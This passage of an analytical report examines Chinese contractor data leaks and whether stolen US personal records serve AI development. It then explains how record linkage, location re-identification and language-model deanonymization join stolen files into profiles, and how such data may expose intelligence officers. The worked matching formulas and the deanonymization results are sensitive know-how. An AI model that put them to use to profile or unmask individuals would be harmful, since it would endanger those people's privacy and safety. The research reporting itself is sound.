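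i-Soon also sold ways to search such material. One product was a lookup database of phone numbers, names and email addresses, which customers could match to social media accounts. The New York Times reported a price of $278,000 for personal information behind accounts on services such as Telegram and Facebook. By comparison, a local government in China paid less than $15,000 for access to a website of the Vietnamese traffic police. The joined product was evidently worth much more, although an ordinary database can do this kind of matching.

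The i-Soon leak is the best authenticated of the contractor leaks. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files had got out. Security researchers matched internet addresses in the files to earlier intrusions. About a year after the leak, US charges described much the same business, as SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives* noted. The charges may not be fully independent confirmation, since the investigators had presumably read the leak. The brochures are sales material, and a line in a spreadsheet is weaker evidence than the stolen data itself.

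The evidence from Knownsec is much weaker. Knownsec is a Beijing security company best known for ZoomEye, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. After a reported leak of its files in November 2025, the security newsletter Risky Bulletin wrote that the company appeared to have kept data from some of the leaky servers it found. The alleged holdings included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data, three terabytes of LG Uplus call records and 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road-planning data.

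Reporters had found the same three datasets, in the same sizes, in i-Soon's spreadsheet 21 months earlier. Two contractors may have held copies of the same files, which would fit a market where stolen data passes from firm to firm. It is at least as likely that someone confused the two leaks or padded the new one with old material. Until somebody produces the files, it would be a mistake to count them as two separate thefts.

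There are other reasons for doubt. *KnownSec Leak* (2025), by the security company StealthMole, reports an Indian dataset in the leaked listing with 5,649 records. If this was the 95-gigabyte collection, each record would average about 17 megabytes, which is possible for a bundle of scanned documents but very large for an ordinary entry about a traveller. The paper also reports counts of Indian internet addresses and domain names by industry. These look like the results of mapping computer networks, which is what ZoomEye does.

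Few people have been able to check the full leak, because it disappeared from GitHub and only a handful had downloaded it. DomainTools' *The KnownSec Leak* (2026) therefore relied on images of 65 documents, though another company, Resecurity, published an analysis of the full leak at the end of December 2025. The leak is reasonable evidence that Knownsec mapped foreign networks but poor evidence that it held immigration and call records.

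Zhenhua Data, based in Shenzhen, shows how much personal data a company can collect without hacking. In September 2020, news organisations in several countries reported on its Overseas Key Information Database, which had entries on about 2.4 million people, including politicians, military officers, business people and their relatives. Somebody had passed a copy to Christopher Balding, an American economist who had taught in China. The copy was damaged, and the Australian security firm Internet 2.0 recovered about a tenth of the entries. Most of the information came from social media, news stories and other public sources. Some appeared to come from confidential records, but the reporters did not establish how Zhenhua had obtained that material.

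Zhenhua told The Guardian that it only combined public data and that no database of two million people existed. The recovered entries, which journalists could compare with the people they described, contradict the second claim at least in part. Nobody has established which agencies, if any, used the database or how useful they found it.

Chinese officials also keep files on people for reasons that have little to do with hacking or machine learning. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes a data centre at Jinan University in Guangzhou that monitors overseas Chinese. The centre serves the Communist Party's "united front" work, the effort to win influence outside the Party, and the paper connects it with the search for ethnic Chinese talent in the semiconductor industry. The paper does not report that the centre uses stolen data, but stolen employment records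 would be of obvious use to a service looking for chip engineers abroad.

### The case that AI is an aim

The Chinese government openly wants data for AI. *The People's Republic of Data*, a brief published in August 2026 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), traces the policy back to 2016, when a five-year plan called data a "basic strategic resource". In April 2020 the Communist Party and the government declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Planners now treat it as an input that firms can value, trade and record on their balance sheets. China set up the National Data Administration in 2023 to build a national data market.

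The agency also promotes an "AI-Ready" standard for datasets. A dataset meets the standard if developers can train a model on it with little preparation and doing so measurably improves the model. The agency's director, Liu Liehong, said that China had built more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) brief describes this programme as part of a larger effort to acquire as much foreign data as possible and combine it for military and intelligence benefit. The brief leaves hacking to the Commission's annual report, whose data chapter is subtitled "How China Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition". The Commission thus presents theft, purchase and commercial use as parts of one process.

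Chinese law is stronger evidence that the state can obtain data than of why it wants the data. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security officers need data, and forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, points out that companies must classify their data, store it locally and seek permission to move it, while the state faces no similar limits.

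These duties require companies to give data to the state, but nothing in the provisions requires an intelligence service to give stolen records to an AI developer. The nearest thing to a public claim that this happens came from an unnamed senior US intelligence official in a Foreign Policy investigation, which the political blog Hot Air (2020) quoted. The official said that Chinese agencies could hand data to companies such as Alibaba and Baidu and get the analysis back within a week. The companies deny it. Even if the official was right, processing data for an agency does not mean that the companies trained their own models on it.

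Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between the civilian economy and the armed forces, could make such exchanges easier. Cory argues that it creates systematic routes from commercial capability to military and intelligence uses. He is describing what the system allows, and gives no example of a stolen personal database that took one of these routes.

The PLA has its own reasons to want data. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers speak of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up commanders' decisions and helps control unmanned weapons. *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, a commentary from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, argues that data quality determines how effective military AI is, so civilian data gathered in peacetime becomes militarily important.

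The argument is plausible for data such as maps, shipping movements or the locations of bases, but harder to apply to a credit history. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April 2026 that China's military sees the value of AI in targeting and "mass data analytics", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. But he was talking about sensor data, which can help a missile find a ship in a way that Social Security numbers cannot.

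Some American analysts see a single strategy behind this. In a 2023 essay for the Hoover Institution, Johnson argued that Xi Jinping's Party intends to steal foreign data and is also building commercial networks that will route it back to Beijing. Miller, who co-chaired the Commission's April 2026 hearing, likewise described the laws, the hacking and the commercial collection to senators as parts of one system for gaining an advantage in decision-making. Lin describes stealing data, keeping access to networks and disrupting them in a crisis as "a single operational continuum". That gives hackers a reason unrelated to AI to stay in a phone network.

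Lin took the claim about AI development from a Justice Department page, so his testimony on that point should not count as separate evidence.

### The case against a single plan

Cory describes Chinese data policy as divided among agencies with overlapping and disputed powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a Party body and a regulator, puts security first, while the National Data Administration (Cory's "National Data Bureau") wants data to circulate. In January 2026 the Cyberspace Administration issued draft rules on financial data that in effect override the central bank's classification. Cory expects security to take priority whenever the two aims conflict, which would tend to keep sensitive files from developers.

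The intelligence customers were even more scattered. If 43 or more bureaus bought data from one contractor, and sometimes acted independently, a central archive of everything stolen would need someone to collect their purchases, remove duplicates and overcome each bureau's wish to keep its own sources. That is not impossible, but rivalry is a better argument against a central archive than against the use of AI, because agencies that refuse to share files can each run the same software on their own data.

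Data quality is another obstacle. The USCC brief reports that Chinese data sits in separate stores with inconsistent formats, and that private firms hesitate to join the state's data market. Official exchanges handled or registered only about a fifth of data transactions in 2024. At the exchange in Guiyang, one of the most active, government agencies and state-owned companies accounted for most of the data sold as of 2023. If officials struggle to standardise the records of companies they control, files stolen from dozens of foreign systems are unlikely to be in better order. Language models can help an analyst search or summarise messy files, but developers who want reliable training data still have to clean it.

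Beijing is also trying hardest to collect a different kind of data. According to the Commission's own brief, the commercial programme concentrates on records from companies, factories and machines, because AI developers have largely exhausted the open web. *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) describes a national build-up of Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" contest while US restrictions limit access to technology. Stolen American insurance files would add little to either collection.

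China has reasons to steal American AI technology, since a stolen model design or chip blueprint would directly help a developer. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Andrew Lohn works, he told the April hearing that even these incentives are "mixed", given that Beijing has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips. Evidence that Chinese hackers want this technology does not show that they took hotel records to help develop AI.

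The dates also count against AI as the original motive. Hackers were inside the Office of Personnel Management and Starwood in 2014, six years before China declared data a factor of production and eight before ChatGPT. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, the same month Equifax discovered its intruders. Large language models can hardly have been the reason for these thefts, and espionage is enough to explain at least the theft of the personnel files. Machine learning existed throughout, however, and an agency could have stored the files in the hope of using them later.

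### Beijing's replies and the Commission's incentives

The Chinese government denies both the hacking and any larger plan behind it. After the charges of March 2025, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations a smear and asked for conclusions based on evidence rather than speculation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in 2020 that the government had not asked, and would not ask, Chinese companies to hand over foreign data in breach of other countries' laws. China's data laws do not contradict this, but outsiders cannot check whether the government keeps this promise, because it can make its demands in secret.

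Chinese media have attacked the Commission directly. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), accused the Commission of hyping China's commercial use of data. It also quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, who said Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. Guancha is a commercial outlet, so this was not an official reply.

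Simon's description is fair but incomplete. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to investigate the national security implications of trade with China and recommend action. A body with this mandate will look for threats, and it has little reason to publish a long account of how poorly Chinese agencies cooperate. Even so, its August brief records the low quality of Chinese data and the reluctance of private firms, which both count against the more alarming picture. The annual report contains 30 recommendations, including restrictions on data brokers, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

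Some of the hearing's witnesses had a commercial stake in the subject, though that does not make their testimony wrong. NTD's *US–China Economic and Security Review Commission Holds Hearing on Beijing's Data Strategy* (2026) lists Lin as co-founder and chief executive of Twenty. Twenty develops AI-assisted hacking tools for the US government, and Forbes reported in 2025 that it had a contract with US Cyber Command worth up to $12.6 million. Cory is a director at the consultancy Crowell Global Advisors. According to the commission's transcript, Edward You, a former FBI agent on the second panel, runs a consulting firm.

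Cory told the Commission that it is impossible to tell from public evidence whether Chinese companies expand abroad partly so that the state can collect foreign data, or whether the data is incidental to their business. In his view the answer matters less than it seems, because the state can demand the data either way. That reasoning is sound for a government choosing a cloud provider, but it doesn't help explain the Equifax theft. Those records were taken deliberately, not collected in the course of business, and the reason is still unknown.

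### What can be said about intent

It is easy to show that Chinese agencies could use AI on stolen data. They buy such data, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and an agency could run one of these models on its files without telling anyone. Showing that this is the aim requires evidence of what officials ordered, what they paid for and what they did with the data.

i-Soon's customers paid for the mailboxes of critics and foreign ministries, and for tools that connected a phone number or an account to a person. These purchases are some evidence of the customers' aim, since police and intelligence officers buy such things to find and watch people. Prosecutors have not described any AI developer among the buyers of i-Soon's stolen data, though one could be among the unidentified customers of Yin and Zhou. The leaked files of another company, GoLaxy, concern AI-assisted propaganda,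 which would again mean running models on personal data.

i-Soon's customers are an imperfect guide to the largest thefts. Its files would not record what MSS headquarters did with personnel records, or what a PLA institute did with credit files. No comparable leak from either is public. Espionage remains the best-supported motive for the Office of Personnel Management theft because of what the files contained. For Equifax, Anthem and Marriott it is a reasonable guess. That anyone took these records in order to train AI is so far an official assertion, and the timing makes it an unlikely first motive.

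It is much more likely that Chinese agencies now use AI to search and summarise some of the stolen data they have. An agency with millions of unread files and access to free models would probably use them unless it had a reason not to. Such use would also be harder to discover than training, which might leave traces in a list of datasets, a contract or the model's output. Running a model on stolen files does not change its weights.

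## How are records from different thefts joined into one profile?

A summary of someone's stolen files is only useful if all the files belong to that person. An ordinary database can join the Anthem, Equifax and Pentagon files by Social Security number. Hotel bookings and call records usually don't include that number, so whoever holds them must use names, dates and addresses to work out which records describe the same person. The joined records about one person, along with anything the analyst has inferred from them, form a profile. No public document shows that anyone has joined these particular files, but the methods are publicly known, and census offices and medical researchers use them routinely.

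### From two files to one list of people

Analysts start by cleaning the records. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of two files that list the same four people. Joining the files on exact first and last name matched only one person, because of stray capitals, hyphens, nicknames and misspellings. Analysts therefore put names and dates into one format, remove titles and punctuation, and look for placeholder dates such as 1 January 1900. They may also need to split an address written as a single line of text into house number, street and town (Binette and Steorts, 2020, *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*).

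Then the analyst cuts down the number of pairs to compare by comparing only records that share a detail, such as a birth date. Specialists call this blocking. Comparing every record in a file of 150 million people with every record in a file of 20 million would take three quadrillion comparisons. If about 25,000 birth dates are equally common, blocking by birth date reduces that to 120 billion, which computers can handle. But the search misses a match if one of a person's two records has a mistyped birth date, so analysts often repeat it using another field.

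Software compares the remaining pairs field by field and can count near matches as partial matches. "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one letter in six, so their similarity is 0.83 by one common measure.

How much an agreement proves depends on two probabilities, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter built into a general theory in 1969. The chance that a field agrees when both records belong to the same person is called m. It is below 1 because people mistype things, move house and change their names. The chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people is called u, and it is higher for common values. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* gives the score for each field as follows, here with logarithms to base 2:

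agreement weight = log2(m / u)

disagreement weight = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. The analyst adds up the weights and sets two cut-offs. Pairs above the upper cut-off count as the same person, pairs below the lower one count as different people, and somebody checks the rest by hand. The published version of *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved that this kind of rule leaves the fewest pairs to check for any error rates the analyst will accept.

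Finally, the analyst merges the linked records into one entry and chooses between conflicting values, such as two addresses. Binette and Steorts warn that people who use the merged data often forget how uncertain the links were. Information added through a doubtful link then looks as reliable as the rest of the profile.

### A worked example

Suppose two files each cover the same 300 million people, and an analyst picks one record at random from each. Before any comparison, the chance that both records belong to the same person is about 1 in 300 million. The analyst then finds that the birth date, surname and postcode match.

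| Field | m | u | m / u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/25,000 | 23,750 | 14.54 | −4.32 |
| Surname | 0.9 | 1/1,000 | 900 | 9.81 | −3.32 |
| Postcode | 0.8 | 1/10,000 | 8,000 | 12.97 | −2.32 |

The agreement weights add up to 37.32. The starting odds are worth −28.16 on the same scale, which leaves 9.16, or odds of about 570 to 1 in favour of a match. Without logarithms:

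(1 / 300,000,000) × 23,750 × 900 × 8,000 ≈ 570

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 300 million strangers, the expected number who share all three values by chance is 0.0012. The chance that the right person's two records agree on all three is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.684. Dividing 0.684 by 0.0012 gives 570.

That 0.684 also means that an analyst who required all three fields to match would miss almost a third of the true pairs. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* describes the same problem with fixed rules like those that link British hospital admissions, which rarely join records from different people but tend to miss some that belong to the same person.

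Odds of 570 to 1 are good enough for most purposes if the analyst is interested in one person, but they produce many errors across a population. Of 100 million pairs of records with this score, about 175,000 would join two different people.

The odds also depend heavily on how common the surname is. If one person in 100 has it, instead of one in 1,000, the odds fall to 57 to 1. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* describes a common remedy, which is to calculate separate weights for common and rare names. This makes the score more accurate, but a common name is still weak evidence of a match. Binette and Steorts cite a medical database in which nearly 16,000 papers had an author called "J. Lee".

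An old address lowers the odds of a match more. If the postcodes differ because the person has moved, the postcode's weight drops from 12.97 to −2.32, and the odds become about 70 to 1 against a match. If the records also shared a first name that one person in 200 has, with an m of 0.9, the odds would still be only about 2.6 to 1 in favour. Ambiguous cases like this are common in real files. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries from a North Carolina voter roll with the same full name, age and sex but different registration numbers. The entries could describe one woman who registered twice or two different women.

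Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent, but within a family they aren't. Twins who live with their parents share a birth date, a surname and a postcode, so one twin's record scores 570 to 1 against the other's, as high as a true match. Where a file has no birth dates, parents and spouses cause the same confusion. Sayers and colleagues point out that records that share a postcode are also more likely to share a street, so counting both as separate evidence inflates the score. First names and identity numbers resolve most of these cases if both files have them.

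### Why removing names protects little

Records without names can also be joined to a profile. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of data on 1.5 million phone users, with each person's location given by the hour and to the area around a phone mast. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the users. By the paper's formula, making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

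Singling someone out means that only one trail in the data passes through all four points. To put a name to that trail, somebody must already know where the person was at those times. Stolen hotel bookings contain this kind of information, since each one places a named guest in a particular building on a particular night.

Critics objected that trails look unique only because the samples are small, and one estimate put the share of unique trails at about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested the critics' method on real data from a million people. From a smaller sample, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. The paper's own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of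 60 million people. The proven minimum is 22% with four points and 87% with five.

Results also vary with how often people use their phones. In Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, but many other residents made too few calls to leave many location records. Miller's testimony that supposedly anonymous datasets can "in many cases" be re-identified is therefore well supported for location data, although the exact share is uncertain.

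### Matching people to anonymous writing

Older linkage methods needed data in neat columns, which gave some protection to people who wrote under a pseudonym. Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models were weakening this protection. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked it to infer eight traits, including age, income and location. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one illustration, it placed a commuter in Melbourne because they had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a local traffic manoeuvre. After the researchers used a commercial tool to remove place names and similar details, the model still identified the location about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

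The researchers in that test decided the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the score measures how well GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The test also did not name anyone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify people, using accounts whose owners could be verified. Some belonged to people who had linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn page. The researchers hid the link and removed direct identifiers, then tested whether models could reconnect the two. In other tests, they split one person's Reddit history in two and asked models to match the halves.

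They reported precision, the share of the system's guesses that were right, and recall, the share of identifiable people it identified correctly. A system can raise its precision by guessing only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

| Test | Candidates | Precision | Recall with language models | Recall with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of a Hacker News account | Open web | 90% | 67% | Not tested |
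| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 99% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit histories separated by a year | 10,000 | 99% | About a third | Close to 0% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% | 0% |

The LinkedIn test is closest to what an intelligence service would do with stolen personnel files, because it starts from a named professional and looks for that person's anonymous account. The system did poorly on the film test because most users had mentioned few films in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

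These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, someone who links a forum account to a professional profile isn't trying to hide. Their forecasts for larger groups are less reliable. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000, and they extended the trend to estimate 27% among 100 million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) shows that simple trend lines of this sort can be very inaccurate. In its example, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. The paper measures success somewhat differently, but the same problem applies to the forecasts by Lermen and colleagues.

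Lermen and colleagues also calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision. To achieve this, it could wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the other accounts. The claim may be true, but their experiment can't establish it because they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

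*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a newer test with better models, generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a public Reddit forum. It then measured how often fifteen combinations of models and settings, most with web search, could name the people. The best five were right about 47–48% of the time, and two of these used the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Once a state has downloaded an open-weight model, a company's rules against identifying people have no effect. Without web search, three open-weight models still named 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

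Removing names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one system, and removed the names of people, places and organisations. At least one of 12 systems still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews, because a job description, a project and a span of years can be distinctive without any name. Heavier rewriting seems to work better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), AI agents identified between 0% and 26% of the people in 53 transcripts that language models had rewritten to hide their identities.

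All these experiments used public posts, interviews or artificial text. Nobody has published a comparable test on stolen government or insurance files, though such files often contain better clues than forum posts.

### What language models add

Language models add little when two files already share plenty of structured data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment that matched people to anonymous Netflix film ratings. Given eight slightly altered ratings, an AI agent running GPT-5 found the right person among 1,000 in 99% of cases, and the older statistical method did so in over 98%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases and the older method in 56–60%. An agent running Claude 4.5 succeeded in only 53.3%, so the advantage depended on the model.

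The gain is larger for names that ordinary software handles badly. Traditional software counts matching letters, so it treats a name in Chinese characters and the same name in the Latin alphabet as different. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that abbreviated names and names typed into the wrong field cause similar failures. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained a language model first to recognise the parts of Indian names and then to decide whether two names belong to one person. They report high precision on identity data with inconsistent spellings across scripts.

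Record-matching systems used to need thousands of example pairs labelled by hand. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) matched records, including personal names, without labelled examples. It runs on a local computer with open-source models and finishes typical jobs in minutes.

Language models can also turn prose into fields that a database can join to other records. In a security-clearance file, an investigator might write that an applicant's brother-in-law works at a consulate in Istanbul. A model can extract the relationship, the employer and the city, and it can do the same for notes in other languages. Models that accept images can read scanned forms, although handwriting and poor scans cause errors.

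Once the records are joined, a language model can turn a question such as "Which submarine engineers have parents living abroad?" into a database search, read the results and write an answer. Users can start with a description instead of the name or number that i-Soon's lookup tool required.

### What they do not fix

A model can't recover a record that nobody stole. If the submarine engineer's clearance questionnaire is missing, a search for relatives abroad will find nothing, and the model may list the engineer as having no foreign family. Outdated and false entries can also mislead, because the model's fluent prose makes a mistake from 2014 look like a current fact.

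False links also occur when a person is in the first file but not the second. Some other record will still be the closest match, and a system that always picks the closest will join the records of two different people. Lermen and colleagues let their system decline to answer for this reason. Wen and Li found that when a system had the right person in its search results but did not choose them, it named somebody else 81.6% of the time instead of declining to answer.

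Wen and Li also replaced some true details in the interviews with false ones. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, but several models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original candidate. That candidate was correct, because the researchers had planted the errors. With a wrong candidate, the same reasoning would dismiss real evidence that the link was false. An invented link is harder to spot than a low score in a traditional system because it comes with a plausible explanation, so an analyst may suspect the wrong person.

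Models' own confidence ratings help to some extent. When Wen and Li counted only the answers that a model rated high confidence, precision rose to 89–97% for the six strongest systems using web search. But another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on only 44% of the answers it rated "high", compared with 97% of those it rated "very high". A service would have to test each model on people the service had already identified before trusting these ratings.

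### Which stolen fields last

| Field | How long it stays true | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | For life | Thousands of people share each one |
| Fingerprints | For life, apart from injury or wear | Somebody must take a new print to compare |
| Genome | For life | Needs a second sample from the person or a relative |
| Parents and siblings | For life | Files may omit estranged or unknown relatives |
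| Social Security number | Usually for life | Many foreign and commercial files don't contain it |
| Passport number | Usually up to ten years | A renewed passport normally has a new number |
| Phone number | Often years | Carriers give abandoned numbers to new customers |
| Home address | Until the next move | Other members of the household share it |
| Employer | Until the next job | Large employers have many staff with similar names |

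If one person in ten moves to a different postcode each year, about 39% of the addresses that were correct when hackers took the Equifax files in 2017 would still be correct in 2026. An analyst who knows the age of the file can allow for this by lowering m for the postcode from 0.8 to 0.31. A disagreement then counts much less against a match. In the moved-house example, the odds against a match fall from about 70 to 1 to about 20 to 1, though the profile still lacks the person's current address.

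Outdated details remain useful for joining files from the same period. Security-clearance questionnaires list past addresses, so they can connect a person's current record to an older hotel or insurance file. Some old facts, such as who worked for an intelligence agency in 2014, also keep their intelligence value even after those people's phone numbers have changed.

Permanent identifiers, such as Social Security numbers, let a thief link new records to ones stolen earlier. The background files stolen from the Office of Personnel Management contained Social Security numbers, as did the Pentagon files that intruders opened in 2025 and 2026. If the same state holds both sets, it can use the numbers to match a soldier's recent job specialty to a decade-old list of relatives and debts, even if the soldier has since moved and paid off the debts.

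## Can the data pick out spies, soldiers and dissidents?

The strongest public evidence that a state has found people through stolen records concerns the CIA. Around 2013, American intelligence officials noticed that Chinese operatives were quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries. Three former officials described this in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* (2020). Surveillance sometimes began as soon as an officer cleared passport control, and it was sometimes so obvious that officials wondered whether the Chinese wanted the CIA to notice.

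The CIA went to places like Djibouti partly to meet and recruit Chinese officials, who were easier to reach there than in Beijing. So Chinese intelligence had good reason to find out which American visitors worked for the CIA and whom they met.

Personnel records could help identify CIA officers abroad, who often pose as diplomats and need paperwork that matches their cover. The files stolen from the Office of Personnel Management covered State Department staff but not the CIA's own, so a supposed diplomat with no file would stand out. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the Beijing embassy after the theft. According to Foreign Policy, Russian intelligence identified some of the CIA officers at the US embassy in Moscow, probably because the government paid them differently from real diplomats. American officials suspected that the information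 about pay came from the stolen files and that China had passed it on.

Travel records are a second kind of clue. Two former CIA officials said that Chinese security services had built databases of flights and passenger lists by about 2010. Former officials also said that Chinese intelligence had stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport, which could help expose officers using false names. Once Chinese agents suspected someone, they could check which Chinese officials had been in the same city on the same days.

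Three former officials described the exposures, but American officials had no "smoking gun" to show how China had done it. They judged that stolen data was the likely explanation, but there were others to consider. Between 2010 and about 2012, China had dismantled the CIA's network of Chinese agents by exploiting a flaw in the system the agency used to communicate with them. A traitor was also possible. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass defence secrets to China.

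The dates also fit poorly with the idea that these thefts led to the first exposures. Hackers took the background-check files in the summer of 2014, at least a year after the pattern began, and the known thefts from Anthem and Marriott also started in 2014. One former official told Foreign Policy that the US had learned of an initial intrusion at the personnel agency in 2012, but no public account shows that hackers took the background files that early. Passenger lists and airport data fit the first exposures better, though the personnel files could have helped with later ones.

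None of these methods needs AI. A clerk with an embassy staff list and a searchable database could find the diplomat who has no file, and an ordinary program could compare salaries or flights. A former senior NSA official told Foreign Policy that Chinese agencies learned between 2010 and 2012 to sift large stolen datasets quickly, but better databases and more staff could explain that speed.

### The merged files of 2015

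Bennett and Hennigan (2015) gave a second account in the Los Angeles Times, *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies*, soon after the personnel theft became public. They reported that American officials had seen evidence that the MSS had combined the clearance files with Anthem's medical data and passenger records stolen from United Airlines. Two officials said that at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists had been compromised as a result.

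These people were easier to expose than trained spies. Bennett told PBS News Hour that they had ordinary jobs and occasionally lent their expertise to the intelligence agencies, work that required a security clearance. Someone with the clearance files could look for engineers whose ordinary jobs did not obviously require a clearance, then check where they had travelled. Bennett also said nobody knew exactly how China was using the information. "Compromised" might mean that China had approached these people, or only that it knew who they were.

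William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, was asked on the record whether adversaries had used the data against American operatives, and he said "Absolutely". How they had used it was classified, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia, China ‘aggressively’ identifying U.S. operatives* (2015). Evanina was also a source for Foreign Policy five years later, so the two investigations are not fully independent. Together they make it likely that China used stolen records to identify some people working for American intelligence. This still rests on officials' assertions, and outsiders can't tell how many people were affected.

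The Los Angeles Times' *China and Russia are cross-indexing hacked data to target U.S. spies* (2015) also quoted Peter W. Singer, who writes about cybersecurity. He said a spy agency could find people to blackmail by comparing the clearance files with the leaked customer list of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people. This would be easy, but there is no public case of it.

### Why an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people

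Finding a soldier in the Pentagon's personnel records takes no inference, because the files list each person's job specialty, such as "infantry". Finding a dissident takes none either if the police already know the name. Spies and anonymous critics are harder to find because no field in the stolen data identifies them. Analysts have to use a program to infer who they are from other fields, and the results are much less reliable when such people are rare.

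Suppose 10 million people travel through a country's airports in a year, and 500 of them are covert intelligence officers. The base rate, meaning the share of a population with the trait being searched for, is 1 in 20,000. A program checks everyone's travel history, catching 99% of the officers and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Officers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are officers |
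|---|---|---|---|
| Travel test alone | 495 | About 10,000 | 4.7% |
| Travel test and a second source | About 446 | About 100 | 82% |

The travel test produces a list of about 10,500 people, of whom roughly 10,000 are innocent. The general formula, with p for the base rate, s for the share of officers caught and f for the false-positive rate, is:

share who are officers = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

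The second row adds a test based on another source, perhaps payroll records, that catches 90% of officers and wrongly flags 1% of other people. This test is worse than the first, but if its mistakes are unrelated to the travel test's mistakes, it clears 99% of the innocent people on the list and keeps 90% of the officers. The share of officers on the list rises from 4.7% to about 82%. This improvement is the main statistical reason to collect many datasets about the same people.

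Real sources rarely make unrelated mistakes. The innocent people whom the travel test flags will include war reporters, aid workers, arms salesmen and consultants, many of whom also have unusual pay, several phones and foreign friends. If the second source wrongly flags 30% of the innocent people already on the list, instead of 1%, about 3,000 of them remain and officers make up only 13% of the list. Wrongly linking a person to a stranger's files causes the same problem, because the stranger's travel and bank records may match each other perfectly.

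Even so, the first list would be very useful to an intelligence service. An analyst would read about 21 files from the list to find one officer, compared with 20,000 files chosen at random. At half an hour per file, checking the whole list would take 5,250 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. Language models could reduce this time by summarising each file. The service could also wait until people on the list travel somewhere important. If 50 of them land in Djibouti in one month, two or three are probably officers, and a large service could follow all 50 for a day.

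The travel test in this example is invented and far more accurate than anything a state is known to have built. The NSA's attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers gives a more realistic idea of the error rates.

### SKYNET

Internal NSA slides from 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept (2015), describe a program called SKYNET. Analysts wanted to know whether phone data could identify couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They had records on about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. The records were acquired from the country's major telecom companies, but the slides don't explain how. The behaviours of interest included travelling between particular cities, calling on arrival, changing SIM cards often, only receiving calls, and staying overnight.

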